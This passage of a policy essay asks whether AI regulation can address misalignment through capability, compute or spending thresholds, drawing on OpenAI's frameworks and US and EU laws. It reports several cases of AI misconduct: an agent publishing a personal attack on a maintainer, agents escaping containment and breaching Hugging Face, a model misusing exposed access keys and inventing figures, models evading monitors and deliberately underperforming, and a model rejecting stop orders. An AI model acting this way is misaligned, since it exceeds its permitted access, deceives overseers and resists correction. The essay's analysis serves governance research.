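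Simulated tests may overstate the danger of ordinary use. Anthropic considers the misconduct in its own cybersecurity incidents unlikely unless Claude is told to conduct a cyberattack, and notes that its products have safeguards the tests lacked. AISI accepts that its July test conditions did not reflect the commercial use of Mythos 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. But misconduct also occurs outside tests. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes an agent that published a personal attack on the maintainer of matplotlib, a popular charting library, to make him reverse his rejection of its code.

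Tests can also miss problems that appear only over long periods. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its existing evaluations had missed unwanted behaviour it saw during internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long stretches, as quoted in Zvi's newsletter. Anthropic held a new 24-hour alignment review before letting Mythos Preview work as an agent more widely inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The institute concludes that tests before deployment are still necessary but should no longer be the main form of control. It would prefer companies to release models in stages, monitor them in use and renew permission repeatedly.

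Emissions rules changed in a similar way after the Volkswagen scandal. Researchers had exposed the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment, and the European Union added road tests to its approval process in 2017. Monitoring a model in real use avoids the problem of artificial scenarios and gives an estimate of how often misconduct occurs. But the model might still behave better when there are signs that it is being monitored, and the monitors may miss some misconduct. Measuring misconduct in real use also means that people are harmed before the rate is known, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. To prevent a catastrophe of that kind, a regulator would have to rely on precursors, and so far only Huang and colleagues' simulations have tested whether their precursors predict anything.

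### OpenAI's own decisions

OpenAI has acted on evidence about a model's disposition without having a perfect measure of it. In September 2026 it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced stricter alignment requirements at every stage of a model's life. In a statement that Zvi quotes, it said that it now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training and that this went beyond its existing safety framework.

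This counts against any claim that dispositions are too vague to act on. Staying within an authorised scope is a fairly concrete standard, since testers can specify what an agent may access and record what it does access. OpenAI's decision to stop a release also made sense because bad results on these tests are informative. Good results would have been much weaker grounds for going ahead.

A company needs less evidence to delay its own product than a regulator needs to block it. OpenAI could act on a hunch, and it did not have to treat its next model the same way. A regulator would have to tell the company which rule it had broken and defend the finding in court. OpenAI also did not publish the rate of lapses above which it would shelve a model, so a rival could not have applied the same test to itself. A legislature could still copy the approach by requiring companies to define each agent's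 scope and test whether the agent stays within it. The legislature would have to decide how many lapses to allow, and if it allowed none, every model would probably fail if tested for long enough.

OpenAI's disclosure policy is more clearly consistent with a measurement problem. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misalignment. It defines misalignment very broadly, as any behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can report a case, and safety staff then decide whether to disclose it publicly. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes targets of six business days for publishing simple cases and 12 for those needing minor investigation. Complex cases, which can involve harm to outsiders,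 have no fixed timetable. The deadline therefore depends on how OpenAI's own staff classify the case.

OpenAI said that no industry-wide standard existed for disclosing AI misbehaviour and that it would develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, The Indian Express reported. An earlier case shows why it needs them. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. The company knew but did not disclose it, partly because it was not a security incident, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI had no category for an agent that exceeded its instructions without breaching security.

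OpenAI published six reports with the framework. In one case, a model looking for a company's earnings figures searched for exposed access keys, used them without permission, failed to find the figures and made them up. In another, OpenAI found 27 instances of an unreleased model altering the summaries it used to continue its own work. These incidents are specific and checkable, but ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's warning that they do not reflect how often misalignment occurs. Calculating that rate would also require the number of runs. A law that counted reported incidents would also penalise the companies that looked hardest for them.

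OpenAI could close some of these gaps by publishing how many runs it monitors and what share its staff flag, even while people disagree about definitions. Other developers could do the same, and the figures would show whether a new model behaves worse than the last one. Regulators would still have to decide what rate is acceptable, but they could use these figures as a starting point.

OpenAI has asked for regulation based on capabilities rather than dispositions. On 9 September, a week before the disclosure policy appeared, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on the company's behalf for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation. For severe risks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also relies on capability thresholds, which it describes as "thresholds we can measure". OpenAI may have preferred capabilities because they are easier to test. It may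 also have preferred a law that would leave decisions like the one on GPT-6.1 Astra to the company.

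## Whether capability thresholds already cover misaligned systems

Capability thresholds already cover misalignment to some extent, so OpenAI's preference for capability-based regulation matters less than it otherwise would. A model that can't break into a power company's network can't do it for a criminal or on its own initiative. A regulator could therefore test for the ability once, without assessing what the model tends to do.

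Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues made an early version of this argument in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). They proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it was misaligned. The reverse is known as an inability argument: if the model lacks the abilities, it is safe enough whoever wants the harm. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, present inability as one basis for a safety case. They apply it to misuse and rely on other defences against misalignment, but the logic works for both:

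P(severe harm) = P(able) × P(ability is used, given that the model is able)

Suppose testers think there is a 1% chance that a model could carry out a certain attack. The risk of that attack is then at most 1%, even if someone or something is certain to try. The testers don't have to estimate how likely an attempt is, whether by criminals, thieves who steal the model, or a model with aims of its own. They also avoid the problem that a model may behave differently when nobody is watching.

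The argument also supports misuse tests in particular, because a model that can do something on its own initiative can normally do it when a criminal with unrestricted access asks. A good misuse test should therefore detect the ability no later than a misalignment test would.

A legislature can define a harm in the same way. The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB-53 includes certain unsupervised conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats this language. The wording avoids treating the model as a criminal, but a court would still have to imagine the human's state of mind, because murder and theft both require intent.

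### The Critical cyber level

OpenAI's safety framework has the clearest threshold of this kind. It defines capability thresholds by what a model might help someone do or might do "on its own". The two levels are "High", for models that significantly increase existing dangers, and "Critical", for models that create a new kind of danger. The framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

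A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended real systems "without human intervention". It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target "given only a high level desired goal". Both conditions concern how much help the model needs, regardless of whose goal it is. A criminal could supply the goal, or the model could arrive at it while trying to finish some other task.

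On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to build exploits from known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. Starting from an ordinary user account, it also gained full control of a hardened operating system.

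These results would be equally alarming whether the attacker were a criminal gang or Astra itself. The threshold therefore covers misalignment without requiring anyone to measure it. But the designation also depended on one company's wording. Anterola and colleagues found that neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic had an equivalent level, so the same results would not have triggered the same duty at either company.

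### Safeguards for Astra

OpenAI's framework was much less clear about what should follow. For a model at the Critical level, it required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out what those measures would be.

OpenAI had to work out new safety requirements in a few weeks. In August, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had already paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in, and it kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller-scale work continued. It restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before announcing the designation, on the grounds that the new requirements were in place. This was arguably consistent with the framework, but the framework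 let OpenAI write its own standard for ending the halt and then decide that it had met that standard.

The standard has separate aims for misuse and misalignment. Safeguards must prevent malicious users from developing exploits or conducting attacks with Astra, and they must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes without authorisation. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported both purposes. The main safeguards affect a hostile customer and a model acting on its own very differently:

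| Safeguard | Hostile customer | Model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Little effect if nobody has made a harmful request |
| Restricted access to advanced cyber features | Keeps out people OpenAI has not approved | No effect on a model inside OpenAI |
| Stricter refusals for high-risk accounts | Blocks a wider range of requests | No effect |
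| Training to stay within authorised scope | Limited effect if the customer authorises the attack | Main defence |
| Monitoring of reasoning and actions | May catch some abuse | Can stop a task, unless the model evades the monitor |
| Isolated research systems | No effect on ordinary customers | Limits what the model can reach |
| Alignment tests before internal use | No effect | Can block use of the model |

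Some safeguards in OpenAI's framework work against both misuse and misalignment. Monitoring for abuse, for example, may also catch a misaligned model that uses a second model to help it. But checking customers' identities does nothing about an agent that no customer controls. A law could copy OpenAI's Critical threshold word for word and still fail to address misalignment if it required only model refusals and customer checks.

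Safeguards against misalignment also raise the problem of testing dispositions again. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model to date. However, AISI figures from the same month rank the two models in the opposite order, with a pre-release version of Astra completing unrequested attacks far more often than Sol. Both sets of results may be accurate, because the versions and scenarios differed. A regulator could be fairly confident that Astra was more capable at hacking, but would have much more trouble deciding which model behaved better.

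### Before release

Like Google's, OpenAI's requirements for misuse and misalignment took effect at different points. For models at the High cyber level, OpenAI required safeguards against misuse before external deployment and against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, which is not clearly either kind of deployment.

OpenAI believes, based on later testing, that the safeguards it then used in its products would have prevented the break-in, but they weren't protecting the research systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. This is a serious weakness in any rule that makes precautions depend on capability,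 because a developer needs the precautions most when it has underestimated a model's capability.

Capability tests can themselves be dangerous. To estimate what a determined attacker could achieve, OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse requests and gives them the best tools available. This helps reveal what a model can do, but it also removes some of the safeguards before anyone knows the model's abilities. If the test shows that the model is incapable of serious harm, that finding can justify skipping precautions afterward, but it can't justify skipping them during the test.

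OpenAI has since moved many of its precautions to earlier stages. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed precautions by stage: containment for research; alignment tests and monitoring for internal use; and protection against both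 misuse and misalignment for external release.

Duties that start too late are therefore a drafting error, which a legislature could correct by making them start during training. The legislature would have to accept that some precautions would apply to models that turn out to be harmless, because developers can't know a model's abilities in advance.

### Insiders

The Critical level describes an attack on well-defended systems. A misaligned model may not need to break in, because its developer may already have given it passwords, source code and computing power. Shah and colleagues suggest treating such a model as an untrusted insider. A model that helps run a company's security systems could do great damage with mediocre hacking skills, just as a bank employee can steal from the vault without knowing how to crack a safe.

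The claim that a misuse test will detect the danger first holds if the criminal and the model start with the same access, but an agent inside OpenAI may start with much more access than any customer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also below the Critical level, since OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical.

In the threshold's defense, the break-in was nowhere near severe harm as OpenAI defines it, and the framework was never meant to prevent every intrusion. Testers could also test for insider threats by giving the model the access it would really have and telling it to do as much harm as possible. This would still be a capability test, but the result would apply only to that setup, and the company would have to repeat the test whenever it gave its agents more access.

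### Uplift and autonomous action

Thresholds based on uplift to people cover misalignment less well. Suppose a skilled hacker and a new model working alone can each break into one type of company network in a week. The model may give the hacker no uplift on any single attack, but a thousand copies of it could attack a thousand companies without him. That would raise the number of attempts in the expected-harm formula, but a trial comparing hackers with and without the model might find no difference. Trials with novices can also understate what a model can do alone, as the computer-based biology study showed.

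OpenAI's High threshold for biological risk covers models that give novices meaningful help. Only the Critical threshold mentions a model that could make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. A model might do large parts of that work alone without reaching the Critical threshold, and the High threshold would cover it only if it helped novices enough.

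Judging a model's risk relative to competitors' models, whatever its merits for misuse, also doesn't work for misalignment. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI admits this publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the competitor. But if another company's agents are out of control, OpenAI's own agents are no less dangerous, and having both may be worse than having either. A legislature that wanted a shared threshold would have to measure misalignment risk in absolute terms, even if it allowed comparisons with other models for misuse.

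### Abilities that criminals have little use for

Some abilities matter for loss of control but would add little to a weapons or hacking threshold. OpenAI put several of these in "Research Categories", which it studies but does not treat as full thresholds. They include undermining safeguards, deliberately underperforming in tests, and surviving and spreading without human help. A criminal might want a model that can evade OpenAI's monitors, but would mainly want help with the attack itself.

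OpenAI requires a risk to meet five criteria before it becomes a full threshold: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with earlier tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI explains that some research categories need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously, while others cause no direct harm but could weaken its safeguards. This is direct evidence that at least one company used measurability to decide which risks got thresholds. But the criteria did not neatly separate misuse from misalignment. OpenAI also made nuclear and radiological weapons a research category, partly because it could not study nuclear weapons development properly without classified information.

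Of these abilities, deliberate underperformance is the biggest problem for the inability argument, which relies on the model doing its best. OpenAI tries to find ways of eliciting the hidden ability or assumes a cautious upper limit. The problem is more pressing with Astra, which could remain undetected when OpenAI instructed it to do badly on tests without getting caught, and which sometimes evaded monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. It was also less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. They still show that testers can measure evasion as a capability without knowing whether the model would ever do it unprompted.

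### A threshold for automated AI research

Automating AI research is a better candidate for a threshold. It would mainly be a commercial advantage, but it could also produce dangerous new models faster than people could test them. OpenAI treats "AI Self-improvement" as a full category in its framework. A model reaches the High level when its effect, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, is like giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The only safeguard the framework specifically requires at that level is stronger security, which protects the model from theft but does little about misalignment.

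The Critical level has two alternative tests. The first is a superhuman AI research scientist. The second is that an improvement as large as that from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), and that the company can sustain this pace for several months. OpenAI rightly calls this second test a lagging indicator. If "several months" means three, the company would have made about 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before it met the test.

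Anterola and colleagues also base their proposed threshold on the observed rate of AI progress. They use three steps:

1. Quantify AI progress.
2. Establish the baseline trend.
3. Test whether a new model breaks the trend.

This requires neither an estimate of harm nor a theory of a model's goals. They argue that one such minimum threshold would cover the wording used by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but they could not do the same for biology.

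Suppose an index of model ability has risen by ten points a year, and new models usually score within three points of the trend. If automation then doubles the pace, the best model will be 2.5 points above the trend after three months, which looks like ordinary variation. After six months it will be five points above, which looks like a real change, but by then the developer may have trained another generation of models. A lower cut-off would give an earlier warning but would sometimes penalise a company for one unusually good model.

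The rate of progress also doesn't show whether a company sped up because, for example, its models are doing the research or because it bought twice as many chips. The cause may matter less than it seems, since overseers would have less time to react either way. But a company could keep its best models for its own researchers, and an index of public releases would miss them, so the threshold would also have to require companies to report results for internal models.

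InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal to base capability limits on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely continuations. OpenAI published its models' past scores, but outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

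### Models above every threshold

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to do serious harm stops working once the model gains that capability. Astra has passed Critical, OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, and if its successors are at least as good at hacking, the threshold will no longer distinguish between them. It will still impose duties, but the hard part will be judging whether the safeguards are sufficient.

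*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes what developers can argue once they can't argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe. They can argue that their controls would stop it or that it is trustworthy enough not to try. For still more powerful systems, they might rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers. Developers can test their controls against misuse by hiring people to attack them, and against misalignment by telling the model to evade them. Trustworthiness is harder to establish because it depends on the model's disposition.

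In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but described full safety cases as an aspiration. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI now requires an approved safety justification for every research task in which a model acts as an agent. This requirement applies whether or not the model has passed a dangerous-capability threshold.

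Outsiders will check some of the evidence. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR, which will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Another, Apollo Research, will spend four months assessing four claims, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

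- training did not reward models for subverting their developers
- strong tests do not bring out subversion
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- their reasoning would reveal it if they did

None of these is a claim about how well a model can hack. Apollo will publish its conclusions, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not findings just because they are unfavourable. Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

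Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have also proposed new capability limits above the present ones. InfoCom reports that they argue even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed each limit. For the first limit, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. It has not specified who would enforce the limits.

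Monitorability is a promising basis for a threshold because testers can tell a model to evade its monitors and count how often it succeeds. A regulator could reasonably stop a developer whose model succeeded too often, without proving that the model would try this unprompted. If the model failed to evade its monitors, the developer could use the monitoring records as evidence of how it behaves, but the regulator would still have to decide what rate of misbehavior is acceptable.

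## Training compute as a trigger that names no risk

Testers can't count how often a model evades its monitors until the model exists. Lawmakers have mostly preferred to use training compute as the trigger. This is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model, and a developer can calculate it before training begins. A compute threshold determines which models a law covers without reference to bioweapons, hacking or loss of control.

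### Counting operations

For a language model, a common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to correct the model takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. An inspector could check this figure against the hardware, since 16,000 chips each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about ten weeks.

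It is not always clear which compute to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data or to repeat part of a run after a crash. They also report that training after the initial stage, which once used about 1% of total training compute, had reached 10 to 20% by mid-2025. Lawmakers have answered some of these questions. California's SB-53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the European Commission counts the compute used to generate artificial data and accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%. When thresholds are factors of ten apart, an error of that size matters little unless the developer is just below one.

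### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler made the main case for compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that it correlates with what models can do, that developers know it early and that outsiders can verify it. A large run is also hard to hide from the company's chip supplier, cloud provider and electricity utility. At the chip speed above, 10^26 operations would occupy about 32,000 chips for three months and cost around $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. Heim and Koessler wanted compute used only as a first filter to select models for closer examination, not to decide which safeguards a model needs.

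A compute threshold also lets legislators agree on which models a law covers without agreeing on why those models are dangerous. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who wants to ban superintelligence, warns of AI "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A compute threshold covers the same models for either danger. This helps with misalignment in particular, because regulators can decide whether the law applies without measuring a model's disposition.

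| Measure | Status in November 2026 | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 | Presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to notify the Commission and to assess and reduce risks |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests |
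| California SB-53 | In force | 10^26, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Incident reports, and a published safety framework from larger developers |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 10^26 and $500 million in revenue | Similar to California's |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Introduced | 10^25 | Halt to development until a new federal department has set rules |

A developer can rebut the European presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. So in practice, the EU uses compute much as Heim and Koessler proposed.

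### A lower threshold for biology

The American order set its biological threshold a thousand times lower than its general one. This tilted the order toward misuse risks, since models of DNA and proteins worry officials mainly because someone might design a pathogen with them. The drafters could make this exception because officials can check the type of training data, just as they can check the amount of compute. ESM3, a protein-design model from 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times the biological threshold but a hundredth of the general one.

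Regulators have no equally convenient type of training data to use for misalignment. The nearest counterpart might be a lower compute threshold for models trained extensively by reinforcement learning on tasks they do alone, because OpenAI found that such training had encouraged its agents to probe the limits of their test environment. But all the leading developers now use reinforcement learning heavily, so this threshold would hardly distinguish one frontier model from another.

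The biological threshold was also narrow, applying only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. The novices in the Boston laboratory trial used general chatbots, which fell under the higher threshold. The order also addressed misalignment, since its definition of the models of concern included those that could evade human control through deception. The compute figures were a substitute for that definition until the Commerce Department wrote its own criteria.

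### How the proxy drifts

A legal proxy is something easy to check that stands in for what lawmakers care about, as an XL Bully's height stands in for its aggression. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, examines rules whose proxies don't serve the rules' purpose, a failure it calls governance misspecification. Such a rule can be overinclusive, covering harmless cases, or underinclusive, missing dangerous ones.

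American export controls on supercomputers went wrong in this way. Officials wanted to keep powerful machines from countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons, and in 1991 they set the limit at 195 million theoretical operations a second. Ordinary computers soon caught up, so the government raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994 and, after several more increases, to 85,000 million in 2000, more than 400 times the original limit. By then, buyers could link cheap, uncontrolled machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. The government still kept this type of limit until 2006.

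As chips get cheaper, more developers cross a fixed training-compute threshold with models that are no longer unusual. The research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10^25 floating-point operations by June 2025. At the same time, better training methods let developers reach the same level of ability with less compute, so some dangerous models may stay below the threshold.

Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly for fixed thresholds to work. In one of her examples, Falcon 180B came out in 2023, and a much smaller version of Llama 3 outperformed it the following year. Judging by their published sizes and training data, the smaller model took about a fifth of the compute to train. Hooker preferred thresholds that change as the field does,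 along with an index that combines several measures of risk.

Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a result that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the European threshold. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the gains depend heavily on scale and have been much smaller for small models. If so, developers far below the threshold will catch up more slowly than they would at the average rate, and a regulator can't adjust the threshold for these gains with a single rate.

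The Chinese company DeepSeek had already shown that a model below the European threshold could be highly capable. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, activates 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. A month later DeepSeek turned it into R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 on difficult mathematics and coding problems. DeepSeek then distilled R1 by training smaller models on its answers, and one with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. The compute count for a distilled model leaves out most of the effort that went into the model it learned from. New York's legislators addressed this in the version of the RAISE Act they passed in 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. Later amendments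 brought the Act closer to California's law.

Reasoning at run time also weakens training compute as a proxy. OpenAI's o1 gives better answers when it has longer to work on a question, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a count of training compute leaves this out. They think the much smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below 10^26, yet it beat many frontier models at coding. Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), expected that a rapid shift to run-time compute would derail governance based on training thresholds. Run-time compute also helps regulators somewhat, because the user has to pay for it again with every task. A criminal who needed hours of it for each attack could launch fewer attacks, and a cloud provider might notice the bill.

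These criticisms mostly defeat the claim that a model below the threshold is safe. They do less to weaken the case for the filter that Heim and Koessler proposed, since the most capable models still tend to come from developers with a great deal of compute. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would use compute to move a model into a stricter category but never to exempt it from one that other tests indicate. That seems the right way to use a proxy whose relation to capability changes over time, but a regulator would then have to run the other tests on models below the threshold, so the filter would save less work.

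### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bill would pause the development of systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a safety and review process in place. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

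The American bill uses the same threshold as the EU, but wrongly covering a harmless model would have far more serious consequences. In the EU, the developer has to do some paperwork and testing and can contest the presumption, whereas the American bill would stop work on the model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the pause would apply to a new model on the scale of one the public has used since March 2023. An American company that repeated DeepSeek's V3 run could continue because it would stay below the threshold. The sponsors could defend a low threshold on the grounds that efficiency gains will make models trained with 10^25 operations more capable each year, but the same gains help developers stay below it.

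The bill also contains a permanent ban based on capabilities. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include systems that match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The criteria listed in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) include speeding up AI research, accessing secured systems without authorisation and continuing to run when a human tries to shut the system down.

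Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection has some merit. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers without authorisation, and in one set of tests Claude Opus 4.6 rejected most valid orders to stop. Nevada made a similar mistake in 2011, when it defined driverless cars so broadly that its new law covered ordinary cars with automatic collision avoidance. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the legislature had to repeal the law and write a more detailed one.

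A company's computing records could settle most disputes about a threshold of 10^25 operations, but lawyers could argue for years over whether a model matches human ability across a broad range of tasks. The bill therefore uses a measurable trigger for the pause and leaves the question of human-level ability to the ban and the new department. It had not passed either chamber by late November. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Sanders plans to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. However, President Trump has said he wants to encourage superintelligence.

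### Covering developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulatory coverage on characteristics of the company. Their sample law applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect such a threshold to need fewer updates, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. It also removes the need to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. American law already regulates many financial institutions based on characteristics such as size.

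A training-compute trigger suits misalignment better than a rule tied to releases. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for customers, but a compute trigger would still have covered its developer. A law could then regulate how the company isolates its tests, protects its research secrets or lets models monitor its security.

A company might try to avoid coverage by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have dealt with such tricks in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. Their answer is weaker if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models. A terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, and its developer may spend far less than $1 billion. Developer-based coverage therefore fits the risk of losing control of the most advanced systems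 better than it fits widespread misuse, even though misuse is usually easier to turn into thresholds.

Revenue is easy to check in a company's accounts, and California's $500 million revenue threshold exempts start-ups from the larger duties. But a laboratory can spend investors' money for years before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised billions of dollars without a product. A spending threshold could cover such a company, although officials would have to decide which expenses count as AI research.

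### From coverage to compliance

Once a law covers a developer, it can require the developer to tell the government about a large training run, or to protect the model's weights from theft, without naming a risk. But if the law requires the developer to assess and reduce risk, someone has to specify which risk and how much reduction is enough.

It is fairly easy to name misalignment in a statute. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill on AI testing, S. 2938, combines a threshold of 10^26 operations with a definition of "adverse AI incident" that includes loss of control and "scheming behavior" alongside weaponisation, according to a summary on the bill-tracking site Congress Docket. It is harder for a covered developer to show that it has dealt with the risk. The developer can test for biological risk with an uplift trial like Amazon's, but it has to test for scheming in simulations, and nobody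 knows how closely these match real use. The compute threshold therefore avoids the legibility gap when determining which developers are covered, but not when judging whether they comply.

The postponement has some value. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a main purpose of regulation at this stage is to find out which properties of models are dangerous. If the law applied only to models with known dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties. A threshold based on compute or spending avoids this, because it covers developers whatever they find.

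Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for a direct trigger if models begin to show something clearly dangerous, such as a robust tendency towards harmful deception. When they wrote in July 2025, most of the evidence came from experiments whose relevance to real use was disputed. The break-ins of 2026 have strengthened the case for such a trigger. But different tests can still rank the same models in opposite orders, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so a developer could dispute a direct trigger by citing a more favourable test.

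## Cost-benefit analysis with and without past cases

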